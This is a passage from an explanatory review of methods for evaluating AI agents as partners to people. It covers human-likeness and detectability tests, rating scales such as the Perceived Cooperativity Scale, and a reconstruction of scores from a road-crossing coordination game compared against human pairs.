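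One measure, dynamic time warping, stretches or compresses parts of two recordings until they line up as well as possible and then adds up the remaining differences. If one car's speeds over four seconds are 1, 2, 3 and 3, and another's are 1, 1, 2 and 3, the distance is zero. The other, the Wasserstein distance, compares how often different positions or actions occur, regardless of their order. A car that brakes and then accelerates can therefore look the same as one that accelerates and then brakes.

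This tolerance makes sense for hammering, since a slightly slower swing can still be human. At a crossing, it could hide the most important differences, because a car that brakes a second late may hit someone. The comparison also used few recordings, since Guo and colleagues had 25 human demonstrations per task and kept only a tenth of them for testing.

Their agent builds its movements from short sequences learned from people. Its movements were closer to the human recordings than those of ordinary reinforcement learning agents, and human judges found it harder to recognise as a machine. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani et al., 2026) refined the method. Its 22 judges mistook the best agent for the human in 43% of trials, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference. However, this agent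 completed only 61% of its tasks, compared with 68% for an agent that used the same learning algorithm but didn't have to move like a person.

The two kinds of test can also rank agents differently. *MIMESIS* (2026) compared programs that imitate chatbot users. Leading general-purpose models scored highest for similarity to human style, but a smaller, specially trained model produced conversations that were harder to tell from real ones.

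### Human or machine?

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that a machine passes a test of intelligence if someone conversing with it can't tell it from a person. *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2022) adapted the idea to a task without conversation. Each participant sat beside a humanoid robot called iCub, and both responded to signals on a screen by pressing buttons. Either a program or another participant in a different room controlled the robot's presses. According to the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia's *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, people had only the timing of the presses to judge whether a person or a program was in control.

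The program varied the robot's timing around an average human profile. Its reaction times stayed within the human range but were not distributed like a person's. Inverse reported that when the program was in control, participants identified it correctly about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Ciardo and colleagues therefore concluded that the robot had passed. When a person was in control, however, participants recognised this more often than chance.

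Taken together, these results suggest that people did notice some difference. Suppose they called the program a machine in 50% of cases and the human-controlled robot a machine in 40%. Their answers about the program would be no better than guesses, but they would still be calling it a machine more often than they did the person. We can measure this directly:

detectability = share of agents called machines − share of people called machines

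In this example, the result is 10 percentage points. It would be zero if judges couldn't tell the two apart at all.

A driving test produced the opposite pattern. *Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reported a study of 69 passengers driven around a 3.4-kilometre circuit of real roads in Guangzhou. Either a person or an AI system drove each of the three stages, and a drape hid the front of the car. Passengers then judged whether the driver was an AI or a human, or said they weren't sure. Their answers were scored from 0 (AI) to 1 (human), so guessing would average 0.5. The estimated average was between 0.26 and 0.40 for the AI and between 0.38 and 0.55 for the human driver. Passengers tended to recognise the AI, but their judgements of the human driver were no better than guesses.

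A third of the passengers worked for WeRide, the company that developed the driving system, so they may have been unusually good at recognising it. Passengers also feel braking and steering that a pedestrian might not notice, so an AI that fails this test could still seem human to a pedestrian. Although passengers could recognise the AI, Li and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two drivers in passengers' ratings of safety and comfort.

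### Games with few clues

A program can also judge whether a player is human. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, trained a neural network to tell people from bots in *Tactical Troops*, a turn-based combat game. It scored 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed and false identifications. An earlier model, which received only 20 summary figures per match, had scored 0.58. The new network may have done better because it received a sequence of up to 250 game states, which showed how a match unfolded, but it also had far more matches to learn from.

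Świechowski and Ślęzak argue that people and bots are harder to tell apart when a game allows only a few simple actions. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, even random choices are a legitimate strategy, so they reveal little about whether the player is a person or a bot. The crossing game provides more clues, but players have only two keys and about six seconds.

This makes it fairly easy for an agent to pass as human there. After the games between people, Yang and colleagues found that participants couldn't reliably tell the rule-based program from a person. In the later experiment, every partner was a copy of a language model, but nobody suspected that the pairings differed from what they had been told. One of these copies, trained on the plain prompt, had about a quarter of the social-norm copy's total score, so an agent can go undetected and still be a poor partner.

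Some studies ask players to compare agents instead of identifying them. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 9 of 15 players chose the same one of three agents as the most human-like, and some said it seemed to adapt to how they played. But no agent, including that one, had an average human-likeness rating above neutral. Other studies include human-likeness in a questionnaire, as *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) did after rounds of Overcooked.

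### AI teammates in a chat

In a larger study, *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), 905 people worked in teams of three without being told that some teammates might be AI. Participants correctly identified AI teammates 30.8% of the time and mistook human teammates for AI 27.6% of the time. Detectability, the difference between these rates, was therefore only about 3 percentage points. Participants could also answer "not sure", which they did in 16.7% of all judgements, so the 30.8% should not be compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

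Teams used text chat to rank items for surviving in the cold, discuss a moral dilemma about a self-driving car or invent a film plot. The agents had instructions to write casually and make occasional small errors, and they sent messages at irregular intervals. They didn't have to move around anyone or react within a fraction of a second, so we can't infer from the result whether people would recognise an agent in a shared dynamic task.

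The study provides more evidence that an agent can seem human without being a good partner. People felt less safe speaking up in teams with agents instructed to be contrarian, even though they mostly failed to identify the agents as AI.

### Is resemblance the right aim?

Yang and colleagues argue that imitating people isn't enough to coordinate well with them. They trained four networks on decisions from the human crossing games, using the same design as the copies of the language model. One learned from all the games, another from the games without a collision, a third from the best and middling games, and the last from only the best. These imitators and the four language-model copies played against each other. None of the imitators matched the copy of the social-norm model, and the imitator trained only on the best games did worse than the other three imitators.

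Their explanation is that an agent trained only on successful games never learns to recover when coordination starts to fail. If both players accelerate, for instance, it has few examples of one of them then backing down. This is plausible, but that imitator also had fewer decisions to learn from. Training all four on the same number of decisions would show how much that difference mattered.

The experiment is better evidence against this method of imitation than against the goal of making agents resemble people. Each network estimates how likely a person would be to accelerate, hold speed or brake, then always picks the most likely action. If people accelerated in 40% of similar situations, held speed in 35% and braked in 25%, a perfectly trained network would accelerate every time, so its actions would match the behaviour of people as a group less closely than its estimates do.

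Better imitation methods might also produce better partners. Dizdarević and colleagues' Hanabi imitators often scored zero at first, but self-play made them far more reliable while keeping them close to human play. In the crossing game, the imitators played only against other programs, so we don't know how well people would have done with them.

Copying people too closely has other drawbacks. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that people sometimes behave unintelligently, and that some intelligent behaviour, such as very fast arithmetic, is inhuman. Very fast reactions often reveal that a video game player is a bot, but a self-driving car that waited as long as a human driver before braking would be more dangerous, even if it seemed more natural. Świechowski and Ślęzak also cite research that links unpredictability with seeming human, so making an agent more natural could make it harder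 to predict.

People also differ from one another. Świechowski and Ślęzak note that an agent trained on the general population will probably behave like an average player. At a crossing where some people push ahead and others give way, an agent that averaged their speeds might not clearly do either.

The main argument for humanlike behaviour is that it lets people use expectations they already have. For example, they can predict a partner's actions by asking what they would do in its place. Li and colleagues cite ease of interaction as a reason to make automated cars drive like people. *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* (2025) offers a similar explanation for some of its results in a turn-based game, where people fought agents trained on their own tactics. Players may have found the agents' choices easier to predict because those choices resembled their own.

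Whether people use these expectations may depend on how they see their partner. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* describes an experiment in which people and a robot responded to different shapes on the same screen. People's reaction times suggested that they kept the robot's task in mind when it was introduced as an intelligent, active partner, but not when it was introduced as a machine that followed fixed rules.

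In *Joint action with artificial agents* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2022), people worked with either a robot or an algorithm that sometimes made mistakes. Some mistakes resembled human memory lapses, while others were mechanical, with the agent tapping back and forth in a loop. People performed more steadily with the robot when its mistakes were human-like, but more steadily with the algorithm when its mistakes were mechanical. Human-like behaviour may therefore help most when a partner's appearance leads people to expect it. For example, a pedestrian who sees an empty driver's seat may not know what to expect, even if the car slows down as a human driver would.

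## What human partners say: ratings and choices

Researchers ask people to rate an agent, rank it against other agents, or choose whether to play with it again. The answers can reveal problems that don't appear in a game log.

### What researchers can ask

The quickest method is to ask people to rate a single statement. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), people who had just played a round of Overcooked rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they and the AI partner had coordinated well as a team. This takes a few seconds, so researchers can repeat it after every round. It also suits the crossing game, where a long questionnaire would take longer than the six-second encounter. But a rating of 3 doesn't show whether the person found the agent slow or hard to predict, and a single answer doesn't show how much of it is due to chance.

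A scale combines several statements about the same quality. If someone misreads one, the others partly make up for it, and researchers can check whether people answer consistently. Many studies borrow existing scales. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compared an Overcooked agent that explained itself with one that didn't. Its 38 participants filled in NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, after each of four 80-second games. At the end they completed an adapted fluency scale and the Godspeed questionnaire, which covers impressions such as likeability and perceived safety. Rewording a scale can change how people understand it, so evidence that the original is valid doesn't automatically apply to the new version.

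Rankings separate agents that might all get 5 out of 7, but they don't show how far apart the agents are. The top agent may still be an annoying partner if the others are worse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore used both ratings and rankings in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. Their 130 participants rated each agent after playing with it, then ranked two agents for fluency, personal preference and mutual understanding. Participants tended to prefer COLE, which also did best with people in the optional-cooperation kitchen of Biswas and colleagues.

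Researchers can give a forced choice real consequences by having people decide whether to play the next round with the agent or alone. This shows whether people want the agent at all. But each person gives only a yes or a no, so detecting a modest preference takes many participants.

### Two scales for cooperation

In April 2026, Attig and colleagues published two scales, one for how cooperative a partner seems and one for how much the partners feel like a team. The first, the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, is based on the eight characteristics of a good agent in joint activity theory. Each statement begins "I had the feeling that". One continues "the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve", and another is about whether the agent's reactions were predictable. People answer from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). Attig and colleagues dropped one of the original 15 statements,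 about whether the agent realised that the partners had different approaches, because people were unsure how to answer it and it fitted poorly with the rest.

The Teaming Perception Scale draws on evolutionary cooperation theory, in which cooperating means accepting a disadvantage so that someone else benefits. Of its nine statements, three are about the team ("The agent and I were a team"), three are about the person's own part ("I supported the agent") and three are about the partner's part ("The agent supported me").

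Both scales also have a version for human partners, which replaces "the agent" with "the person". Researchers can therefore ask people the same questions in human-human and human-AI pairs, instead of only comparing agents with each other.

Attig and colleagues tested the scales with 409 people in three studies. In the first, 94 students played Hanabi. In the second, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot. In the third, 133 electric car drivers rated Tesla's trip planner. The third study used only the first scale because a trip planner can hardly be considered a teammate.

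To measure reliability, they used Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who agree strongly with one statement in a scale also tend to agree strongly with the others. For *k* statements with similar spreads and an average correlation of *r*, it is

*α* = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With 14 statements and an average correlation of 0.5 between them, alpha is 7/7.5, or about 0.93. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale's average alpha was also 0.93. With three statements and the same correlation, alpha would be 0.75. A high alpha shows that people answer the statements consistently, but it doesn't show what the statements measure. Fourteen statements that all measured a general liking for the agent would also have a high alpha.

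### A person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent

In the Hanabi study, each student played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. The rule-based agent's strategies came from human play. The learned agent had trained by playing with the rule-based one, and agents that train with a single partner often play badly with others. After each pair of games, the students learned whether their partner was a person or a program, then filled in both scales. Because Hanabi is turn-based, these ratings don't measure how people judge an agent's timing.

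The average ratings, with each scale's reliability across all the studies that used it, were:

| | Reliability (alpha) | Person | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceived cooperativity** | 0.93 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| **Teaming: the team** | 0.91 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| **Teaming: partner's part** | 0.77 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| **Teaming: own part** | 0.55 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
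| **Teaming: overall** | 0.88 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

Participants rated the learned agent as much less cooperative than the person (effect size 1.23) or the rule-based agent (1.22). Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Participants rated the person as slightly more cooperative than the rule-based agent (0.23). They also rated the learned agent much lower on overall teaming than the person (1.20) or the rule-based agent (1.05), while the difference between the person and the rule-based agent could be due to chance.

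Human partners, who were other students, were rated only 4.1 out of 6 for cooperativity, so an agent's 3.7 is close to the human level. Hanabi allows partners so little communication that even a person has trouble keeping the other informed. On the single statement about predictability, the person and the rule-based agent both averaged 3.7, and the learned agent averaged 2.3. The widest gap between the person and the rule-based agent was in ratings of whether they could detect difficulties on the way to the goal (4.2 for the person, 3.4 for the agent).

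People rated their own part about the same whoever they played with. They may think of themselves as cooperative, and there is little opportunity to be uncooperative in Hanabi. The overall teaming score includes these self-ratings, so it makes the learned agent look better than the separate ratings of the team and the partner do. Attig and colleagues recommend reporting the self, team and partner ratings separately.

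Two of the nine statements are about whether each partner put their own goals aside for the other. Both players in Hanabi have the same goal, and students were especially unsure how to respond to the statement about their partner. These statements would make more sense in the crossing game, where a player who yields gives up the 50 points for passing first.

Attig and colleagues did not test the scales against game scores or error rates, so the learned agent may have got low ratings because its moves were confusing or because it lost its partners points. The cooperativity ratings also correlated strongly with ratings of the partner's competence, at 0.74 on average. People gave both ratings in the same session, so one overall impression may have influenced both.

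### Equal scores, different opinions

An earlier Hanabi study is better evidence that people judge a partner by more than the score. Siu et al. (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had people play with a rule-based agent and a learned one without telling them which was which. The scores did not differ reliably, but people preferred the rule-based agent. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the learned agent unpredictable and untrustworthy, and disliked it even when the team scored well.

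The 2026 study also included ratings of a human partner on the same scale, and a simple rule-based agent was rated close to the human. The study tested only one learned agent, which had been trained in a way that often causes problems, so it doesn't show that learned agents generally make worse partners. In a 2025 study of 241 players, Siu and colleagues found that some learned agents, trained with a method that discourages private conventions, got higher teamwork ratings than the rule-based ones.

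That larger study also found a correlation of 0.35 between the score and the teamwork rating. The correlation fell to 0.20 when Siu and colleagues left out an agent that played at random, which people disliked and scored badly with. At 0.20, the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. Participants earned an extra dollar for every point of their average score, so they had good reason to care about the score.

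Siu and colleagues also gave participants a button to press whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, the agent had enough information to determine that the card was unplayable. A button like this captures a reaction while the move is fresh and lets researchers trace it to a particular action, which a questionnaire at the end of several games can't do.

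### Warmth, competence and the choice to play again

*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) studied Coins, a game in which a partner can also be a rival, unlike Hanabi, where players share one score. Two players of different colours move around a small room and collect coins. In the original version, whoever takes a coin gains 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points. A player can therefore do well by taking coins of both colours, although the pair does best if both stick to their own.

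McKee and colleagues made four agents by combining two settings. The first was whether the agent was trained for its own points alone (an SVO angle of 0°) or for a balance between both players' points (45°), so the researchers knew in advance which agents were selfish. The second was whether the agent moved as planned or was made clumsy by a 50% chance at each step of making a substitute move.

After each one-minute round, participants rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the other player was. The first two ratings made up a measure of warmth and the last two a measure of competence. In the first two studies, with 101 and 99 people, participants also compared pairs of agents and said which they preferred. The second study changed the payoffs so that nobody lost points. In the third, 301 people each played with a single agent and then chose whether to play another round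 with it or alone.

Ratings of warmth and competence together predicted these preferences better than the participant's own score did. On a measure of fit where 0 means no predictive value and 1 is the maximum, the ratings reached 0.44 in the first study and the score reached 0.36. In the third study, the ratings reached 0.24 and the score 0.10. McKee and colleagues also found that adding the ratings to the score improved the prediction.

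People's choices depended mostly on how warm they found the agent. In the third study, each step up in rated warmth multiplied the odds of playing again with the agent by 2.1. For someone equally likely to choose either option, one step would raise the chance of choosing the agent from 50% to about 68%. Rated competence had no clear effect on this choice. In the first two studies, people were slightly less likely to prefer an agent they had rated as more competent when the agents were rated equally warm.

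McKee and colleagues had not expected skill to matter so little, but the game may explain why. A skilful selfish agent takes more of its partner's coins than a clumsy one, and people preferred the clumsy one. They might tolerate clumsiness less in Overcooked, where a clumsy agent loses points for both cooks. Still, the result fits what Mayer and colleagues found in the interception game, where people favoured agents that kept the two scores close over agents with high scores.

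As in the interception game, people gave their ratings just before choosing, which may have influenced the choice. But the choice affected their next round and their pay, so it is better evidence than another rating would be. In written comments, some participants described a discomfort that the scales didn't measure. They felt guilty about taking coins from an agent that was too nice to take theirs, so a partner can seem warm and still be uncomfortable to play with.

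### Ratings and scores in Overcooked

Recent Overcooked studies often use short lists of single statements. In the November 2026 study *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens. After every game they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the agent:

- adapted to them when making decisions
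- was consistent in its actions
- acted like a human
- frequently got in their way
- was frustrating

They also rated how much they enjoyed playing with it and how well it coordinated with them.

The study introduced CECP, an agent trained with varied partners in many kitchens. It earned more points with people than any of the other five agents, and people rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way. The written results don't mention an advantage in consistency or human-likeness, so CECP doesn't seem to have been rated better on everything.

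Each of these qualities is measured by one statement, which people may interpret differently. For example, an agent that always blocks the same corridor is consistent, but a participant might hesitate to rate it that way. With seven statements and five rival agents, there are also 35 possible comparisons. Even if people felt the same about all six agents, one or two of these comparisons would be expected to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

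Rankings and scores also agreed on the best agent in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026). After playing with three agents, 48 of the 66 participants ranked PIP first, and it also had the highest average score, at 476 points. The second-highest scorer averaged 370 points and got 8 first places, while the third averaged 356 and got 10. The differences between these two agents are too small to show a real disagreement between rankings and scores.

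Ratings differed from scores more noticeably in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which reports the 119-person study mentioned earlier. The adaptive agent reliably outscored both comparison agents, but participants rated it reliably higher than only one of them for fluency and trust.

People may still have cared about the extra points. The experimenters discarded questionnaires from people who failed attention checks. Judging from the published statistics, this left scores from roughly 86 people but ratings from only 64. With fewer ratings, a real difference is easier to miss.

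### Winning, order and time

People who have just delivered a lot of soup may rate their partner generously on everything. When the highest-scoring agent also gets the best ratings, as CECP did, it is hard to tell whether people noticed how the agent adapted or were just pleased with the result. Researchers can check by comparing ratings only between games with similar scores. If people still rate one agent as more adaptive, the score is unlikely to be the reason.

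The order of play matters too. People improve with practice, so the last agent has a more skilful partner than the first. They also rate the first agent before they have anything to compare it with. Having people play with the agents in random order helps, but six agents can appear in 720 orders, and 73 people can cover only about a tenth of them. Order can be balanced more evenly with six orders, chosen so that every agent appears once in each position and comes directly after every other agent once. In the 2026 Hanabi study, the human partner always came before or after both agents, so practice could have affected ratings of the human partner differently from ratings of the agents.

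A questionnaire that covers too much play can hide differences between situations. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), 30 people played with three agents in random order and filled in one questionnaire about each agent after playing three kitchens with it. The kitchens came in the same order for every agent, so the order didn't favour any of them. But an agent that was helpful in the first kitchen and constantly in the way in the last might get a middling rating, or a poor one if people mostly remembered the end. Attig and colleagues advise collecting ratings after each episode instead.

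Most of these opinions are also first impressions. The median session in the November 2026 study lasted 34 minutes, including all six agents and the questionnaires, and the third Coins study took about 6 minutes. An agent that needs several rounds to learn a person's habits could get poor ratings at first and better ones later, and one that seems pleasant at first might become tiresome after a week. The Teaming Perception Scale is meant to track how a sense of being a team develops over repeated work, but Attig and colleagues have so far tested it only in short sessions. To see how opinions change, researchers would need the same people to work with the same agent for weeks and fill in the scale along the way.

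## Comparing human-AI pairs with human-human pairs

If a person and an agent total 100 points in the crossing game, that may be good or bad, depending on what two people would have scored. Pairs of people vary a great deal, so researchers also have to decide which people to compare the agent with. Five comparisons answer different questions:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| **The average human pair** | Do people usually do better with the agent than with another person from the same group? |
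| **The best human pairs** | Does the agent help people do as well as the most successful pairs? |
| **Practised pairs** | Could the agent replace a regular partner who knows the person's habits? |
| **An expert partner** | Does the agent help an ordinary player as much as a skilled person would? |
| **The same person with both kinds of partner** | Does this person do better with the agent or with a human? |

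An agent can compare well with one human partner and badly with another. A warehouse robot might be a better partner for a new employee than another newcomer would be, but it might slow down someone who would otherwise work with a colleague of ten years.

The average pair is the easiest to measure because any group of participants will do, but the average includes people who never learned to play the game well. Practised pairs take longer to produce, and the crossing experiment, which hid the players' identities from each other, didn't include any.

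Having the same people play with both human and AI partners removes a common source of error. If an agent's partners happen to be quick at video games, the pairs will score well even if the agent is mediocre. Attig and colleagues avoided this in their Hanabi study by having every student play with a person and with both agents.

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, plan a related correction for a study of 100 players. In their game, one partner fires a lunar lander's main engine and the other fires its side thrusters, so neither can land it alone. They will compare each player's results with that player's own baseline instead of the group average, so that an agent doesn't get credit for being paired with good pilots. The study won't include human-human pairs, so it can rank the agents but can't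 show whether any of them is as good a partner as a person.

### Partners linked by touch

In an early study, *Physical Collaboration of Human-Human and Human-Robot Teams*, Reed and Peshkin (2008) compared people working alone, with another person and with a robot. Participants moved to targets while feeling the forces their partner applied. Two people were faster than one, even though each considered the other a hindrance. The recorded forces showed that the partners had taken on different roles, which they could only have negotiated through touch.

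Reed and Peshkin then programmed a robot to imitate a human partner. Participants believed it was a person, but they did not take on specialised roles as they had with a real person, and they did not gain the extra speed that human pairs had. If Reed and Peshkin had only asked participants what they thought their partner was, the robot would have seemed to match a human.

*For Motion Assistance Humans Prefer to Rely on a Robot* (Ivanova, Carboni and colleagues, 2020) reports that the robot reproduced recorded human forces. It could therefore push at a plausible moment, but like a recorded car in an open-loop test, it couldn't respond when the person tried to settle who would do what. This may be why the roles never emerged.

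Ivanova and colleagues tested a robot that could respond. They had 44 people follow a moving target by bending one wrist, for 30 seconds at a time. A motorised handle pulled each person's wrist toward the partner's position:

turning force = stiffness × (partner's angle − person's angle)

The partner could be another participant, the responsive robot or a fixed guide that followed the target exactly. Each person tried all three at eight levels of stiffness, in random order. Ivanova and colleagues made the robot about as unsteady as the person using it, so that the robot wouldn't have an advantage in skill.

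When the connection was stiff enough for people to feel a partner, they judged the robot to be as human-like as a real person. But they rated it as more predictable and more helpful than the person, and preferred it. They recognised the fixed guide as a machine and ranked it highest, though its lead over the robot could be due to chance.

The partner's skill also matters in these tasks. The review *Human-machine-human interaction in motor control and rehabilitation* (2021) reports that people who are physically linked generally do better with a more skilled partner, though some studies found that even a less skilled partner helped. So an agent that outperforms an average human partner may still be less useful than a skilled human partner.

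### One expert in the kitchen

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) compared CoMeDi, an agent that plays Overcooked, with a human expert. CoMeDi had learned from eight artificial partners trained to use different strategies. In two kitchens, 25 people recruited online played two 40-second rounds with CoMeDi and with each of three other agents. A separate group of eight people played in person with the expert, who had trained to adapt to different styles of play. They weren't allowed to discuss what to do.

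In a ring-shaped kitchen, where the cooks easily block each other, people delivered an average of 3.68 dishes with CoMeDi and 3.25 with the expert. Averages with the other agents ranged from 2.08 to 2.48. CoMeDi's lead over the expert is less than one extra dish every two rounds. If there were no real difference between them, a gap at least this large would occur about 4.5% of the time.

The result was clearer in a small, simple kitchen, where people averaged 4.72 dishes with CoMeDi. They averaged 4.28 with the second-best agent, which also reliably beat the expert. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that people could adapt to the agents more easily in this kitchen because the agents' movements were easy to follow.

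These comparisons involved only one expert, so a different expert might have beaten CoMeDi. The eight people also played with the expert after all the agents, so they had had more practice by then. Because each person played with both CoMeDi and the expert, Sarkar and colleagues could have compared each person's two results, but their published test compares the two groups of results instead.

Two experts might also deliver far more dishes than an ordinary player paired with an expert. In the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi averaged 5.36 dishes when it played with a copy of itself, much more than people averaged with either partner.

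### Reconstructing the crossing scores

Yang and colleagues compared human-AI pairs with the average human pair. In the live test, 24 people each played 18 games with each of the four agents distilled from DeepSeek. The human baseline came from 3,456 earlier games among 96 other people. When people played with the social-norm agent, the total score was 43% above this baseline.

Yang and colleagues report most of the live results as ratios, but there is enough information to reconstruct the approximate scores. The social-norm agent's own score was 24% above the average for a player in a human pair, and its human partners averaged 68 points. If *h* is the average score of one player in a human pair, the total minus the agent's score must equal its partner's:

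1.43 × 2*h* − 1.24 × *h* = 68

So 1.62*h* = 68, and *h* is about 42. We can calculate the other scores from their ratios to the social-norm agent's results. The following figures are therefore a reconstruction, except for the published 68:

| | Agent | Human partner | Total | Compared with human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | – | 42 each | 84 | – |
| **Social-norm agent** | 52 | 68 | 120 | +43% |
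| **Risk-averse agent** | 47 | 60 | 107 | +28% |
| **Predict-the-opponent agent** | 48 | 32 | 80 | −5% |
| **Plain-prompt agent** | about 21 | about 9 | about 30 | about −64% |

Two other sets of published figures support the reconstruction. The 96 people averaged 41.5 points each in games with one another, or 83 per pair. The 24 people in the live test averaged about 42 points each over all their games, which is also the average of the four human scores in the table.

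### Where the extra points went

Games with the social-norm agent produced 36 more points than games between two people. The human partner's score was 26 points higher and the agent's was 10 points higher, so people got almost three quarters of the gain.

The pair's total score rises only if they collide less often or spend less time changing speed. Letting the partner go first doesn't raise it, because one player always gets the 50-point bonus unless they collide. How the points are divided depends mostly on who passes first and who adjusts more.

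If both players changed speed equally and collisions were equally common in both roles, the human partner must have passed first in about two thirds of the games with the social-norm agent. In games with the predict-the-opponent agent, the agent would have passed first about two thirds of the time.

The risk-averse agent also beat the average human pair, by 28%, although its prompt included none of the social norms. Beating the average pair is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned human social norms. The social-norm agent's 12% lead over the risk-averse agent is better evidence, partly because the same 24 people played with both agents.

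The risk-averse and predict-the-opponent agents had almost the same self-scores, 47 and 48, but people averaged 60 points with the risk-averse agent and only 32 with the predict-the-opponent agent. A developer who looked only at the self-scores would have missed this difference.

### How much human pairs differed

The 96 people played in 32 groups of three, and Yang and colleagues published each person's average score in games with the other two. Every member played equally often, so doubling the average for the three gives the group's average total per game:

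| Group | Average total per game |
|---|---|
| **Best group (H19)** | 128 |
| **Middle of the 32 groups** | 89 |
| **Average of all groups** | 83 |
| **Worst group (H22)** | 26 |

Only one human-human pair, H19, scored higher than the 120 points that people averaged with the social-norm agent. Three other pairs scored 113 or 114, above the risk-averse agent's 107. A few very low scores pull down the human-human average, so the social-norm agent's lead is smaller when measured against the median, at about 35%.

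H19's 8-point lead over the agent is not very secure. Each group played 108 games between its members, and turning one good game into a collision would lower the group's average by more than 3 points, so two or three more collisions would have erased the lead. H19 also probably had some luck, since it is the best of 32 groups. The agent's 120 is an average over all its partners, and the best of them may have scored more with it than H19 did.

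The best and worst groups were both men in their thirties, so age and sex do not explain the difference. Individual skill doesn't seem to explain all of it either. The members of H22 averaged 13 points with each other and 39 with the rule-based program, while the members of H19 averaged 64 with each other and 50 with the program. Some people may have styles that fit together well or badly. But each person played the program only 36 times, so one or two collisions could also have changed these averages considerably.

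These games also allow a small comparison, because the same people played with both human partners and the program. The 96 people averaged about 41 points with each other and 39 with the program, a difference that Yang and colleagues found could be due to chance. However, the program was not always a well-behaved partner, because it varied its play to expose people to different styles. It played aggressively in a third of its games, neutrally in another third and yielded in the rest.

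With so much variation, the 24 people in the live test might have been unusually good players. Based on the spread of the 32 groups, another 24 people playing together in eight groups of three would usually average within about 17 points of the human baseline. The social-norm agent's 36-point lead is about twice that, so luck in recruiting participants is unlikely to explain all of it.

The way Yang and colleagues paid the 96 people probably also affected the baseline. They ranked participants by points collected and paid the top player twice as much as the bottom one, so a player who gave up points to help a partner could fall in the ranking. The baseline therefore measures coordination between people who were partly competing, and two people paid for their joint total might have done better.

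A perfectly coordinated pair could score more than 140 points from any starting condition. For example, if two players start even, one can accelerate for half a second, losing about 8 points, and pass safely while the other holds speed. Both the average human pair and the social-norm agent's pairs scored well below that total.

### How much a collision should count

A pair scores −250 points for a collision, and two good crossings barely make up for it. Small differences in the number of collisions can therefore produce large differences in the average score.

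A game without a collision scores at most 150 points, so the reconstructed totals put an upper limit on the collision rate. Human pairs collided in at most 16.5% of their games, and the social-norm agent and its partners in at most 7.5%. The real rates are probably lower, because few games reach 150 points.

To see how much the penalty matters, suppose that both kinds of pair averaged 125 points when they didn't collide. To produce totals of 84 and 120, human pairs would have collided in 10.9% of games and people paired with the agent in 1.3%. With the same games but a different penalty, the results would be:

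| Pair's total in a collision | Two people | Person and social-norm agent | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 111 | 123 | 11% |
| **−125** | 98 | 122 | 25% |
| **−250, as in the experiment** | 84 | 120 | 43% |
| **−500** | 57 | 117 | 106% |

In this example, the agent has the higher total under every penalty, but its lead varies from 11% to 106% with no change in how anyone plays. The penalty would affect the lead less if the agent also helped people score more in games without a collision. People would probably drive differently under a different penalty, so this calculation can't predict the result of an experiment that used one.

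The size of the penalty could also change how the agents rank. Suppose the risk-averse agent never collided and averaged 107 points, while the social-norm agent collided in 1.3% of its games, as in the example. The risk-averse agent would have the higher average if the pair lost more than about 1,200 points for a collision. A penalty that large might be more realistic for a street, where being hit by a car is far worse than waiting a few seconds.

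Reporting the collision rate, the average score without a collision and each player's share of the points would make the comparison much easier to interpret. Readers could then decide how much a collision should count.

### What the scores leave out

Yang and colleagues set out to make agents that coordinate with people in an effective, considerate and natural way. Their live test measured scores but did not include ratings of how considerate or natural the agents seemed. People did not detect the agents, but that doesn't show what they thought of the agents' behaviour.

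An average of 68 points suggests that people benefited from playing with the social-norm agent. They may still have found some encounters unpleasant, for instance if the agent slowed down so late that they expected a collision. Asking players after each crossing how considerate their partner was, in both the human-AI and human-human games, would have shown whether they found the agent as considerate as another person.

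## What distorts the comparison: speed, identity, information and practice

People scored 43% more with the social-norm agent than pairs of people did with each other, but the two sets of games differed in other ways besides the partner. The agent received exact measurements of both players' movements and had finished learning before its first game. The people in the human pairs judged speeds by eye, learned as they played, and each earned more by outranking the other. Any of these differences could have widened or narrowed the gap, regardless of how well the agent coordinated.

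### The same agent at two speeds

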